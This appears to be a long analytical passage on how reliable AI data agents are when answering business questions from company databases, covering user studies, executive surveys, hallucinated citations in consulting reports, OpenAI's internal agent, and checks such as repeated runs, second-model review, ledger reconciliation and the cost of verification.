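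In 2024, Ning and colleagues asked people to find and fix errors in SQL queries written by a model, either by editing the SQL directly or with the help of a step-by-step explanation, a diagram or a chat. None of the three aids significantly improved accuracy or speed over direct editing. Participants preferred the step-by-step explanation, and those without expertise found it more useful. Participants liked the chat least because it often introduced new errors. They all knew their task was to repair queries, whereas a manager reading a figure isn't warned to look for errors.

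*Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes an experiment in which a general instruction to be sceptical had hardly any effect on how people used an AI's advice. Participants did notice when the advice got worse, and trusted it less and less. Their trust didn't fully return when the advice improved, so after a period of bad answers, a company's managers could keep ignoring an agent even once it has been repaired.

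A more specific signal, such as a confidence score beside each answer, might work better. Shaw and Nave suggest this but didn't test it. The score would also have to be accurate. The agents' forecast ranges in Argo-Bench were far too narrow, and relying on ranges like these would mislead a reader about the uncertainty as well as the figure.

Another common idea is to require people to commit to an estimate before they see the AI's answer. Every executive in the Nvidia experiment wrote down a forecast first, and the ChatGPT group still moved towards higher and less accurate forecasts. But because everybody made a first estimate, the experiment can't show whether people without one would have moved further.

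An estimate could be more useful for company data, because managers often have a rough idea of the right figure. A manager who expects revenue of about $300 and sees $500 has a reason to ask why, and would catch the duplicating join. The manager would not catch an error of a few percent this way, or any error on a subject they don't know.

Designers can also choose whether the AI's answer appears automatically or only when the user asks for it. Marcoccia and colleagues tested both in separate but otherwise nearly identical experiments. With no money at stake, people who had to ask for the AI's answer got 11% of the film questions right and declined 2%, while people who saw it automatically got 7% right and declined 1%. Having to ask made little difference, probably because most people asked anyway.

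Pay and feedback changed people's behaviour more clearly than any warning did, but they are working conditions, not interface features. To test the interface itself, Ipeirotis and Zheng propose planting queries that run but return the wrong result, then measuring how many of these errors people catch and how often they are confident in the ones they miss. Published tests of this kind on data agents are hard to find, so the share of such errors that users notice remains unknown.

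## Surveys of executives and published incidents

Without such tests, the closest evidence comes from executives' survey answers and published failures. Most surveys ask about AI in general, so a respondent who reports using AI for decisions may have had a chatbot summarise a market report and never asked a data agent for last quarter's revenue. Companies that sell AI software or advice also fund most of these surveys.

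### How leaders use AI in decisions

McKinsey's annual survey is the largest recent one that asks leaders about decisions. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,719 people in 97 countries who answered it in May and June 2026. McKinsey asked the 1,490 who use AI in their own jobs which benefits and drawbacks on a list "describe your experience". Half chose the statement that AI helps them make better decisions. The 1,490 included 654 chief executives and other top officers, and the results were similar at every level.

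The survey question measures what respondents believe, and the executives who consulted ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price made worse forecasts while showing signs of greater confidence. McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has an interest in good news about the technology.

The consultancy Capgemini surveyed 500 top executives, including 100 chief executives, in August and September 2025. *AI-Augmented Executive Decision-Making* (Sneider, 2026) reports that more than half used AI to support strategic decisions. Only about one in six of those surveyed did so "actively", and the other users did so "selectively".

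The highest figures come from a Harris Poll of 800 senior executives for Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI agents. In *AI agents run companies, but do data chiefs actually trust them?*, Dayanand reports that 86% rely on agents for daily work. In McKinsey's survey, only 40% of respondents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue said their company was scaling up its use of agents. The two surveys asked different questions, and Dataiku's respondents were data leaders, whose teams often build the agents, so they don't represent executives generally.

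Dayanand also reports that 72% of executives would approve critical decisions made by agents even if they couldn't review the reasoning. Later in the article, Dayanand describes the same 72% as executives who "do not insist on explainability". These claims differ, because an executive who doesn't ask an agent to explain itself may still check its figure against a dashboard. Without the survey question's original wording, the 72% is weak evidence of what these executives would do.

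### How often people check

An earlier McKinsey survey asked how much of generative AI's output employees check before using it. IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows* reports that 27% of respondents whose organisations use generative AI said employees review all of it, and a similar share said employees check 20% or less. *The state of AI in 2025* (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025) lists a McKinsey survey of 1,491 people in July 2024, which is probably the source of these answers.

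The question's examples were a chatbot's reply to a customer and a marketing image, and didn't include a figure for a manager. Respondents also had to estimate what their colleagues do, which few people in a large company can know. McKinsey's 2026 edition doesn't report this share. For that edition, McKinsey asked whether the company has decided "how and when model outputs need a human in the loop". A company can have such a policy even if its staff ignore it.

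Other surveys seem to contradict each other on how carefully people check AI's work. EliteContentMarketer's *AI Hallucination Rate 2026*, a collection of statistics, cites a survey by the review site TrustRadius in which 94% of business technology buyers who had used AI for purchase research said they check its answers at least some of the time. In the Dataiku poll, only 19% of executives always require an agent to show its work before approving a decision.

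The two results are compatible. If everyone in a company checked one answer in ten, all would check "at least some of the time" and none would check "always". Neither question measures how many answers go unchecked.

### How often mistakes cause harm

Four surveys asked whether AI mistakes had already done damage. *AI Mistakes Already Impacting Business, Say IT Leaders* (Mousicos, 2026) describes one for the software company GoTo, and Dayanand's article covers Dataiku's. The accounting firm EY ran the third. The Star's *Most companies suffer some risk-related financial loss deploying AI, EY survey shows* (2025) covers it, and the software developer Appinventiv reports further results from it. LeoDex's news summary *KPMG* describes the fourth, a study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne.

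| Sponsor | Who answered | Harm they reported | What the sponsor sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoTo | 1,250 IT decision-makers, November 2025 to January 2026 | About 25% say AI mistakes have affected customers, clients or profits | Communication and IT-support software |
| Dataiku | 800 senior executives | 59% had disruptions in the past year from hallucinations, faulty logic or flawed output | Software for building and managing AI agents |
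| EY | 975 executives who oversee AI at companies with sales above $1 billion, July and August 2025 | 99% had some AI-related financial loss | Advice, including on AI risk |
| KPMG and the University of Melbourne | Over 48,000 people in 47 countries | 56% made mistakes because they relied on unverified AI output | Advice, including on AI governance |

The results range from 25% to 99% largely because the surveys asked different questions. EY counted any financial loss from AI-related risks, which can include legal trouble as well as wrong answers. The estimated total of $4.4 billion is about $4.5 million per company surveyed, or less than half a percent of annual sales for companies of this size.

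In the KPMG study, a "mistake" could be anything from a wrong date in an email to a wrong budget. LeoDex attributes the 56% to "AI users" in its headline but to everyone surveyed in its text. If only half the respondents used AI, 56% of users would be 28% of the sample.

GoTo's survey is the most useful of the four because it covered consequences and because GoTo gains less from alarm about errors than a company that sells ways to prevent them. But IT leaders hear about broken systems more often than about wrong revenue figures in finance meetings.

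None of these percentages is an error rate. Suppose a team gets n answers a year and each has an independent chance p of causing a disruption. The chance of at least one disruption in the year is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each team gets 1,000 answers a year and about one in 1,100 causes a disruption, 59% of teams would have at least one disruption in a year. With 100 answers a year, the same share would result if about one in 110 did. The same poll result could therefore come from very reliable agents that people use constantly or from much worse ones that they use twice a week.

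Respondents can also count only the mistakes that someone found, so a survey of managers would probably have missed most of the answers at Thumbtack that came from the wrong table.

### Two figures with no study behind them

Articles about AI errors often repeat the claims that hallucinations cost businesses $67.4 billion in 2024 and that 47% of enterprise AI users made a major business decision based on hallucinated content.

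*The Hidden Cost Crisis* (Spivack, 2025), an essay that argues for automated fact-checking, credits the $67.4 billion figure to AllAboutAI, a website that publishes AI statistics. *AI Hallucinations Are Costing Businesses $67.4 Billion a Year*, by the marketing agency Four Dots, also credits AllAboutAI, which it lists as a "primary compilation source". Four Dots sells a tool in which five AI models check one another.

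Later writers cited these two instead of AllAboutAI. *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* attributes the $67.4 billion figure to "Nova Spivack's research", and DesignRush's *$67.4 Billion in Losses Shows the Cost of Trusting AI Without Oversight* attributes it to Four Dots. All four sources got the figure directly or indirectly from AllAboutAI, so they are not independent estimates.

Spivack applied the $67 billion figure to hallucinations of every kind worldwide, but Yaseen's *THE $67 BILLION NUMERICAL HALLUCINATION PROBLEM* presents it as the yearly cost of invented numbers to technology companies.

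None of these writers explains whose losses AllAboutAI counted or how it added them up. Blake (2026), in *AI Hallucinations Surge as Data Quality Falters*, repeats the total but warns that it comes from a single, uncorroborated source. The total isn't absurd, since about 15,000 large companies would lose $67.4 billion if they lost as much as those in EY's survey. But EY's figure also covers other AI risks, and this rough comparison doesn't verify AllAboutAI's total.

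The 47% is even harder to pin down, because writers disagree about who the people were, what they did and who surveyed them.

| Account | Who the 47% are | What they based decisions on | Source credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spivack | Enterprise AI users | "Potentially inaccurate" AI content | A 2025 Deloitte survey |
| Four Dots | Executives | AI content they had not verified | A 2025 Deloitte survey with a different title |
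| Sneider | Enterprise AI users, in 2024 | Hallucinated content | "Industry surveys" |
| Appinventiv | Enterprise AI users | Hallucinated content | AllAboutAI's 2026 dataset |

These wordings describe different things, because unverified content may be correct. An executive who admits to acting on hallucinated content must have discovered the error afterwards. Sneider adds that the share rose as models became more fluent, but gives no earlier figure for comparison.

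Neither Spivack nor Four Dots links to the Deloitte survey, and none of the four accounts gives the survey's sample or the question it asked. EliteContentMarketer's collection, which names the publisher of each statistic, includes neither the 47% nor the $67.4 billion. Neither figure has a traceable original study, so both are a poor basis for a company to estimate its own risk.

### The KPMG and Deloitte reports

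The best-documented recent incidents involve consulting firms. In October 2025, KPMG published a report on agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks with little supervision. GPTZero, which sells tools for detecting AI text and invented references, checked the report's 45 citations. *Report on AI use in business rife with AI hallucinations* (Sherman, 2026) quotes its results. Five citations cited real sources accurately, 28 cited real sources with altered titles or invented details, and 12 were too vague or flawed for GPTZero to tell whether a source existed.

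GPTZero also judged that about half of the claims based on these citations were fake or misattributed. It has a product to promote, but the *Financial Times* confirmed some of the report's errors, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. These were in accounts of AI use at the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London. All four organisations disputed what KPMG had written about them.

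The news site The Register found an error in KPMG's report that is closer to the kind a data agent makes. The report stated that 55% of chief executives in KPMG's own research ranked AI as a top investment priority, but the correct figure was 71%. KPMG removed the report in June 2026 and said it was reviewing how the report came to be published. It had been in circulation for about eight months by then, according to EMARKETER's *AI hallucinations spark a trust crisis for consulting firms*.

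Deloitte's Australian firm partly refunded the government in October 2025 for a report that cost about $290,000. The report contained references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court case (Fortune, 2025). A revised version disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure service. Deloitte Canada faced similar complaints about a government report, which cited a paper that its supposed co-author said did not exist. Deloitte Canada told Fortune that it had used AI only to support a few citations and that the corrections didn't affect the findings. In May 2026, EY withdrew a report after GPTZero found footnotes that led to missing pages or to pages without the cited information.

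All of these cases concern reports written for publication or for clients, not answers that an agent gave from a company's own database. They show that professional firms can publish AI errors without noticing them, but they provide no evidence of how often data agents return wrong figures.

### Why errors in internal data stay private

Public accounts of AI failures contain no documented case in which a wrong AI answer from internal data reached a named company's board, a regulatory filing or a budget. *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses*, an overview by the law firm Foley & Lardner, gives a real example for public services, a New York City chatbot that gave illegal advice, but its example for financial data is a hypothetical assistant that quotes an outdated interest rate. Similarly, Yaseen's article opens with an unnamed company whose AI reports 34% growth in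 daily users when the true figure is 19%.

The closest case to a real one is the health insurer's blended readmission rate, but Thoughtworks doesn't name the insurer.

The lack of public cases doesn't mean that such errors are rare. Anyone can look up a footnote in a KPMG report, but only people with access to a company's data warehouse can check its refund total. If an employee finds a mistake in a slide, the company can correct it without telling anyone. Even a company that had to correct a public filing could describe a calculation error without mentioning AI.

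Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about AI. Foley & Lardner argues that customers find a company's reliance on faulty AI more unsettling than ordinary human error. In Capgemini's survey, only 11% of executives publicly disclosed that they use AI in business decisions, and concern about reputation was a main reason for not disclosing it.

Sneider describes how the head of the games company Krafton consulted ChatGPT about avoiding a $250 million payment. His use of the chatbot became public when the dispute reached a Delaware court. ChatGPT gave him advice on strategy, not a figure from Krafton's records.

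### What incident collections can show

Several organisations collect AI failures, but they depend on someone else reporting them, so a mistake in a budget that nobody discovers is never counted. The AI Incident Database, for example, built its KPMG entry from press articles and GPTZero's own account. EliteContentMarketer cites a count of 362 incidents in this database for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The rise could reflect more errors, more use of AI or more journalists looking for errors.

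Summaries in these collections can also omit detail. OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, describes the citations and case studies as mostly "fabricated or misattributed". That wording doesn't distinguish the 28 altered citations to real sources from the 12 that GPTZero couldn't trace. The OECD labels the summary as AI-generated.

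Court records document one kind of AI error, invented material, more fully. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had listed 2,041 legal decisions involving such material by September 2026, including some in which AI use was only alleged. Judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases that a lawyer cites, and the opposing side gains by exposing a false one. A manager's revenue slide rarely gets that scrutiny, so the contrast between thousands of legal cases and no public budget cases reflects differences in checking more than differences in how common the errors are.

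Companies that sell AI tools also publish statistics on failures. One of them, ChatSee, claims that hallucinations make up under 10% of 10,000 failures. Even if the count is accurate, it gives the share of failures that were hallucinations, not the share of answers. If 900 of the failures were hallucinations, for example, the hallucination rate would be 4.5% if the systems had given 20,000 answers, but 0.009% if they had given ten million.

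The share also depends on which failures people notice, and silent errors are the easiest to miss. If users had overlooked another 5,000 hallucinations, the true share would be 5,900 out of 15,000, or 39%.

If "hallucination" means only an invented figure, the remaining 90% would include any real figures given for the wrong quantity. The share of hallucinations could therefore be low even if many answers to business questions were wrong.

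## How companies check answers before acting on them

Few people outside a company can spot a wrong figure in its internal reports, so the company has to catch errors itself, ideally before anyone acts on them. OpenAI has published the fullest account of how one company tries to do this.

### OpenAI's data agent

OpenAI's staff call the agent Kepler. Xu and colleagues list six layers of background information that it can draw on:

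| Layer | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Table usage | Column names and types, which tables feed which, and past queries |
| Human annotations | Notes by experts on what a table means and its known faults |
| Code enrichment | A description that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes after reading the code that builds the table |
| Company documents | Slack threads, Google Docs and Notion pages on launches, outages and metric definitions |
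| Memory | Saved corrections from earlier conversations |
| Live queries | A direct look at the table when the notes are missing or old |

The third layer helps the agent tell similar tables apart. If the code behind a table removes logged-out users, Codex can find that filter in the code, even though the column names don't show it. According to ByteByteGo, Codex does this every night in batches of 100 to 200 tables, spending five to ten minutes on each table. Even if it processes all the tables in a batch at once, running the batches one after another for all 90,000 tables would take at least 37 hours. VentureBeat says the job covers important tables. A question about an obscure table therefore probably gets the least background information, and the person asking is also less likely to know what the answer should be.

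OpenAI's team first gave the agent all past queries, which didn't work because most were one-off explorations. It then ranked them, putting the queries behind heavily used dashboards at the top. OpenAI gives no figure for the improvement. Anthropic gained less than a point from letting its own agent search past queries.

OpenAI's data agent can save a user's correction for that user, for a Slack channel or for the whole company. If someone points out that "daily active users" should count only people who sent a message, and the agent saves this for the whole company, the next person to ask gets the corrected count. Mistaken corrections spread in the same way, and a rule that suits one team may be wrong for another. In the talk *AI Agents to Make Sense of Data at OpenAI*, Xu concedes that among these saved corrections "there are bad memories too, absolutely." At the time, the team was still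 looking for a way to test them.

To test its agent, OpenAI has staff write reference queries, called golden queries, for common or important questions, such as the number of weekly ChatGPT users. Software runs the agent's query and the golden query, and a model compares both the SQL and the results, because two differently written queries can be equally correct. OpenAI runs these tests continuously while it changes the agent. They are good at catching changes that break something that used to work, but less informative about unusual questions that nobody thought to include. Neither Xu nor her colleague Emma Tang gives a pass rate, and Xu says only that the agent is right most of the time.

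Kepler can query only the tables that the person asking may already see. This protects confidential data, but it can change the answer. Xu and colleagues write that when access is missing, the agent either points this out or falls back on other datasets the user may read. Two managers with different permissions could then get different figures for the same question. *Genie Agents concepts*, the data company Databricks' guide to its own agent, explains that each user sees only the rows they have permission to see. A regional manager who asks for total sales may therefore get a correct sum for only one region.

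Each reply includes a summary of the agent's assumptions and steps and a link to the query results. Users can also watch the agent's reasoning as it works and interrupt it. These features help only users who read them. If a manager copies just the headline number into a slide, the slide omits assumptions such as the agent's default date range.

Some of the agent's errors have been easy to spot. Without enough background information, it once put the number of ChatGPT users at 5 million instead of 800 million, and it took a question about Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to be about a video game character. Tang was more worried about the agent choosing a plausible table too quickly, which she called "a really big problem". Her team rewrote the prompt to make the agent compare more tables before starting its analysis. She says the results improved but again gives no numbers. Xu says the team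 also plans more checks, such as having the agent compare its result with a dashboard.

### Checks on the query and the data

A question to a data agent can meet seven kinds of check on its way to a decision. Few companies use all of them.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-approved query | A wrong formula, join or table, if the question is covered | Questions without an approved query, and approvals that are out of date |
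| Freshness test | Data that has not arrived | Data that arrived on time but is wrong |
| Row counts and totals | Duplicated or missing rows | A correct sum of the wrong quantity |
| Repeated runs | Questions the model reads differently each time | Mistakes the model makes every time |
| Second model as reviewer | A calculation that doesn't fit the question | A company definition that neither model has |
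| Reconciliation with the ledger | A wrong total, whatever the cause | Figures the ledger doesn't hold, and a right total split wrongly |
| Sign-off by a named person | A result that a specialist would recognise as wrong | An error too small to look odd |

**Approved queries.** Databricks lets experts save "trusted assets", which are queries and functions with blanks for details such as the region. When its agent uses one, the answer comes from logic that a person has checked. Experts can also save ordinary example queries, but these only guide the model as it writes new SQL, so the logic behind the answer may not have been checked.

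Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* describes a list of questions, each with a correct query and optional fields for who verified it and when. If a new question resembles a saved one, the model uses the saved query to write its own. In Snowflake's sample entry, "profit" is the sale amount minus the cost. If a manager asked for California's profit after refunds, the model might well rely on that saved query and return a figure with no refunds subtracted.

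Snowflake warns that inaccurate saved queries can make the agent less accurate. Snowflake's *Optimize an existing semantic view or model with verified queries* explains how the software can take the meaning of "active" from one approved query and suggest it as a filter for every question about active users, which is useful if the definition is right. Approvals don't expire, so someone has to check the queries again when the finance team changes a rule.

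The strongest evidence for approved logic comes from Ye's test, which was independent of the two companies. Ready-made calculations gave the right answer to all 176 questions they covered. This result applies to calculations that software runs as written and is weaker evidence for queries that a model only imitates.

Companies can also use expert queries to test an agent. Databricks' *Test and monitor a Genie Agent* recommends two to four phrasings of each test question and allows up to 500 questions. Users can click a button to have the agent write the answer key, which Databricks tells them to review. Without review, an agent that chose the wrong revenue table for the answer key would pass the test by choosing it again.

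**Freshness tests.** Data engineers check whether a table was updated on time. At OpenAI, every table has a note on how fresh its data should be. *Context is Key* (2026), an opinion article from INFORMS, the operations research society, argues that agents can't tell preliminary numbers from final ones unless they are labeled, while an experienced analyst knows that quarter-end figures take time to become final.

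A table can pass a freshness test and still give the wrong answer. Salesforce's *Agentic Transformation Pitfall* gives the example of marketing leads, which can gain or lose "qualified" status after a quarter ends. The total for that quarter in a live table can therefore keep changing, so the official figure comes from a copy taken at quarter-end. A freshness test would also pass a table that is missing records because of a logging fault, as long as some records keep arriving.

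There is better evidence for keeping data up to date than for testing whether it is. In *ChurnBench*'s simulated company, scheduled updates prevented most of the errors caused by old data. A test only shows that an update is late, so its value depends on whether the agent then stops or adds a warning.

Software can compare the number of rows before and after a join, or check that the parts of a total add up. For the company with two orders, it would detect that the joined table adds up to $500 and the orders table to $300, but not that the manager wanted net revenue.

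In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested such checks in a system from their own company, Numberz.ai. The system looks for references to tables that don't exist, joins between columns with few values in common, placeholder codes such as −1 that a sum would treat as real values, and numbers in the reply that no query returned. It then shows the answer, shows it with a warning or withholds it.

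The researchers planted 60 errors of each of these four kinds in correct answers, and the system withheld all 240. It did much worse on the mistakes that GPT-5.1 made by itself on BIRD, which were mostly of other kinds. It withheld only 43.7% of those wrong answers, along with 35.7% of the right ones. A seller who demonstrates a check on planted errors will therefore tend to overstate how well it works.

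Venkat and Anjali give an example of why answers need checking. To count the sites in one state that hold a certain chemical, a query searches the location column and returns 2. The true answer is 213, because staff stopped filling in that column years ago and the state now appears only in the site's code. The table exists and the sum is right, so nothing looks broken.

They then tried a revised rule on Spider. Their checks removed 166 answers from the group that the system would have shown without a warning, but 157 of those answers were right. The researchers designed the checks for messier records than these benchmarks contain. The checks may do better on such records, but nobody has tested that yet.

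### Repeated runs

Numberz.ai's system got most of its useful signal from running each question five times and counting how many runs, including the one shown to the user, gave the same result. The counts below come from a second run on BIRD and the run on Spider.

| Runs that agreed with the answer shown | BIRD: right | BIRD: wrong | Spider: right | Spider: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five | 970 | 107 | 849 | 40 |
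| Three | 95 | 35 | 27 | 7 |
| Two or fewer | 110 | 107 | 34 | 26 |

When at least four runs agreed, the answer was right about 90% of the time on the BIRD benchmark and 96% on Spider. When two or fewer agreed, it was right a little more than half the time. Disagreement between runs is a good reason to ask an analyst to check the answer.

An answer can be wrong even when repeated runs agree on it. At least four runs agreed on 43% of the wrong answers on the BIRD benchmark and 55% on Spider, because the model had misread the question in the same way each time. A different model graded the answers, and people checked only ten of its grades, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the researchers report results that count against their own product's original design, which makes their account more credible than most sellers' tests.

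*What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (Richardson, 2026) found that agreement among a model's repeated answers was least informative on simpler queries, because the model often gave the same wrong answer every time. This is a problem for managers, whose questions tend to be simple to calculate but easy to misread.

Five runs use about five times as much computing as one. If the runs happen in parallel, the user barely notices. In Venkat and Anjali's second BIRD test, half of the questions took less than 18 seconds. But querying a very large warehouse five times can be expensive. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests comparing which tables and columns the queries use, without running them. Richardson's results suggest this would lose little, since comparing the queries' text or structure predicted correctness at least as well as comparing their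 results.

### A second model as reviewer

Richardson also tested using a model to review SQL written by another model. GPT-4o-mini wrote queries for 800 BIRD questions and got 45% right. Another model then read each question and query and estimated whether the query was correct. The table shows how often each signal rated a randomly chosen right query above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

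| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.50 |
| Repeated runs produce the same query | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o reviews the query | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviews the query | 0.78 |
| Both reviews combined | 0.82 |

The first row confirms that running without an error is no evidence that a query is right. The two reviewers did better together because they made different mistakes. Even so, when Richardson set a threshold so that the system answered only the more promising questions, it answered 27% of the questions and got 24% of those wrong. The model that wrote the SQL was old and weak. A better one would make fewer errors, but they might be harder to spot.

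Models are poor at judging their own work. After GPT-4o-mini had reviewed and revised its queries, it was at least 90% confident in 99% of them, but 47% were right. Tang says that OpenAI's agent, which rates its own performance after each task, is "fairly good" at this. It runs on a much stronger model, so she may be right, but she gives no data. In Databricks' Inspect feature, which is still in preview, the agent writes small queries to check the filters, dates and joins in its first attempt. The documentation gives no accuracy figures either.

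Another way to check an answer is to have a model from a different company answer the question independently. Venkat and Anjali did this once for each Spider question, comparing GPT-5.1's results with Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The results differed on 28% of the questions, and GPT-5.1 was right on 81% of those, so most of the disagreements were false alarms. Overall, GPT-5.1 was right on 92.6% of the questions. These figures imply that the comparison flagged roughly 70% of GPT-5.1's errors, and that GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time when the two models agreed.

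A second model that checks the first one's answer can miss an error when neither has seen the company's definition of a term. In another of Venkat and Anjali's cases, someone asked a system how much water an organisation had used. The system read the storage records and reported the weight of stored products that contain water. The organisation measures use from the records of what staff handed out, and a reviewer that didn't know this rule could easily have approved the answer.

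### The ledger and the signature

A company's general ledger is the official record behind its accounts. Finance staff reconcile a figure by comparing it with the ledger and explaining any difference. Because the ledger doesn't depend on the agent's choice of table or its SQL, this check can catch a wrong total even if nobody knows what caused the error. If the ledger shows net revenue of $250, answers of $300, $500 and $50 would all fail the check.

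Reconciliation works only for figures in the ledger, such as sales and refunds. For other figures, such as weekly users or readmission rates, a company can compare the agent's answer with a certified dashboard. When Salesforce's marketing staff asked an agent twice for the previous quarter's qualified leads, it answered 50,000 and then 75,000, while the official dashboard showed 100,000. (Salesforce changed the numbers to protect its data.) Salesforce, which sells the dashboard software, says that its agent now matches the dashboard every time, but it hasn't published a test.

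Reconciliation can also miss a wrong answer. If an agent assigns $150 of revenue to the north and $100 to the south, when the true figures are $120 and $130, the total is still correct at $250. A tolerance of 1% would also have accepted the Thumbtack answer that was 0.3% off because it came from the wrong table. I know of no controlled test of reconciliation for data agents, but it is the only check here that uses evidence the agent didn't produce or choose.

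With sign-off, a named person approves the figure. Databricks users can press "Request review" to send the answer to someone who manages the agent and can confirm or correct it. At the health insurer, a clinical reviewer caught the error in the blended readmission rate, which the user had missed. The reviewer and an engineer then took weeks to fix the cause, according to Thoughtworks.

That is one case from a consultancy, and the controlled evidence is less encouraging. Analysts who could read the SQL still submitted many plausible but wrong answers in Ipeirotis and Zheng's experiment. Sign-off is more useful when the reviewer can compare the figure with something, such as the ledger or last quarter's report, and has enough time to do it.

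### Matching the check to the stakes

Checking every answer by hand would cost more than most answers are worth. A check saves money when it costs less than the product of the error rate, the share of errors it catches, and the loss from acting on an error.

Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, an analyst catches 70% of the errors, and a check takes two hours at $75 an hour, or $150. The check pays if the loss is greater than

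150 / (0.10 × 0.70) ≈ $2,140.

A product team might ask an agent 30 questions in an afternoon to find out why sign-ups fell. A false lead might waste half a day, or about $400. Checking one answer saves 0.07 × $400 = $28 on average and costs $150, so the team would lose money by checking them all. It should check only the one or two figures it decides to act on, because an error in those would cost more.

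An error in a board paper figure might cost $100,000 by leading to a badly set budget. The same check then saves $7,000 on average. If further checks were equally good and independent, the second would save $2,100, the third $630 and the fourth $189, while the fifth would cost more than it saves. Real checks are rarely independent. Two analysts who read the same outdated definition will both approve the same wrong number, so the second check should use different evidence, such as the ledger.

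A company can also use a cheap check to decide when to pay for an expensive one. For example, it could run each question five times, at an extra cost of $1, and call the analyst only if fewer than four runs agree. On the BIRD figures above, this would flag 57% of wrong answers and 17% of right ones. The analyst would check about 21 answers in every 100, and the average cost per answer would fall from $150 to about $33. The smallest loss from a wrong answer that would justify checking falls to a little over $800. But the two steps together catch only about 40% of errors, compared with 70% when the analyst checks everything, so this method suits moderately important decisions better than board papers.

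These calculations depend on an error rate that most companies don't know. If the rate is 2% instead of 10%, the threshold for the analyst's check rises from $2,140 to about $10,700. A company can estimate the rate by having an analyst check a random sample of answers, including those nobody complained about. If 10 out of 100 are wrong, the true rate is probably between 5% and 18%, which puts the threshold between about $1,200 and $4,400. That range is narrow enough to show that a figure for the board needs the check and an afternoon's exploration doesn't.

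### What bank regulators ask for

Banks have had formal duties to test their models for years. The main US guidance, known as SR 11-7, covered quantitative models such as those that estimate loan losses. Regulatory Council's *Bank AI Audits* reports that three federal regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with guidance that excludes generative and agentic AI. The new guidance would therefore not cover a data agent built on a language model.

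That doesn't free banks from overseeing such tools. Regulatory Council, a compliance news site, advises auditors to ask which decisions an excluded tool influences, whose data it uses and who approved it. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) similarly argues that banks still have to manage the risk, even though regulators have signalled that the technology moves too fast for definitive guidance.

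Bank regulators have since given their own examiners guidance on inspecting AI. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, followed in November. The OCC (2026) framework, which uses the term "Super Intelligence", has sections on human control, testing, documentation and independent challenge, and covers activities including risk management. Newsroom America describes it as a resource for examiners, not new expectations for banks. A bank that uses an agent's figures in its risk reports should still expect an examiner to ask how it tests the agent and who reviews the results.

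### The sceptics, and the errors people make

Some analysts think companies should not rely on these agents for important figures. In TDWI's *Agentic BI Is Still Not Ready for Enterprise Prime Time*, the industry analyst James Kobielus recommends using language models to take questions and explain results, and conventional software to calculate the numbers.

His evidence is thin. He compared ChatGPT's analysis of his investments with his wealth manager's and found large differences. He also found that ChatGPT invented titles of works he had never written, and he complains that such tools make arithmetic errors and don't show their sources. When an agent runs SQL, the database does the arithmetic, and both OpenAI's and Databricks' agents show the queries they ran.

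His recommendation is stronger than his evidence for it. What he recommends closely resembles a semantic layer, and tests of semantic layers support using one for questions that its definitions cover. Thumbtack's results also support his caution, since the agent there usually changed which tables it used or how it interpreted the question between runs.

The usual reply is that people make mistakes too. Xu says that before the company had its agent, a question as simple as the number of ChatGPT Pro users in Italy could take "two quick meetings, and five Slack threads." Xu also showed the audience a 160-line query and admitted to having no idea whether it was wrong. People can also leave a row out of a spreadsheet without getting any warning.

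Measured error rates for people vary widely. The participants in Ipeirotis and Zheng's study who wrote their own SQL got 64% of the questions right, and 22% of all their answers were silent errors. The data engineers and students who set the human score on BIRD got 93%. Auditors found faults in more than half of the items in one subset of BIRD, where people had written the questions and golden queries. None of these people were working with their own company's data, which they would know much better, so the figures probably overstate how often an experienced analyst gets a routine question wrong.

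An agent with the same error rate as an analyst can pose a greater risk because it answers more questions. If an analyst answers ten questions a week and an agent answers 200, and each is wrong 5% of the time, the analyst produces on average one wrong figure every two weeks and the agent produces ten a week. The agent may still leave the company better informed, because many of those 200 questions would otherwise have been left unanswered or answered with a guess. But the same number of reviewers now has 20 times as many answers to check.

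An analyst can ask what a manager means by revenue and may remember last quarter's figure. But an agent can keep a full trace of every query, which makes mistakes easier to investigate. If a company finds one wrong refund total, it can search the traces for every other answer that used the same table, which is much harder to do with spreadsheets on people's laptops.
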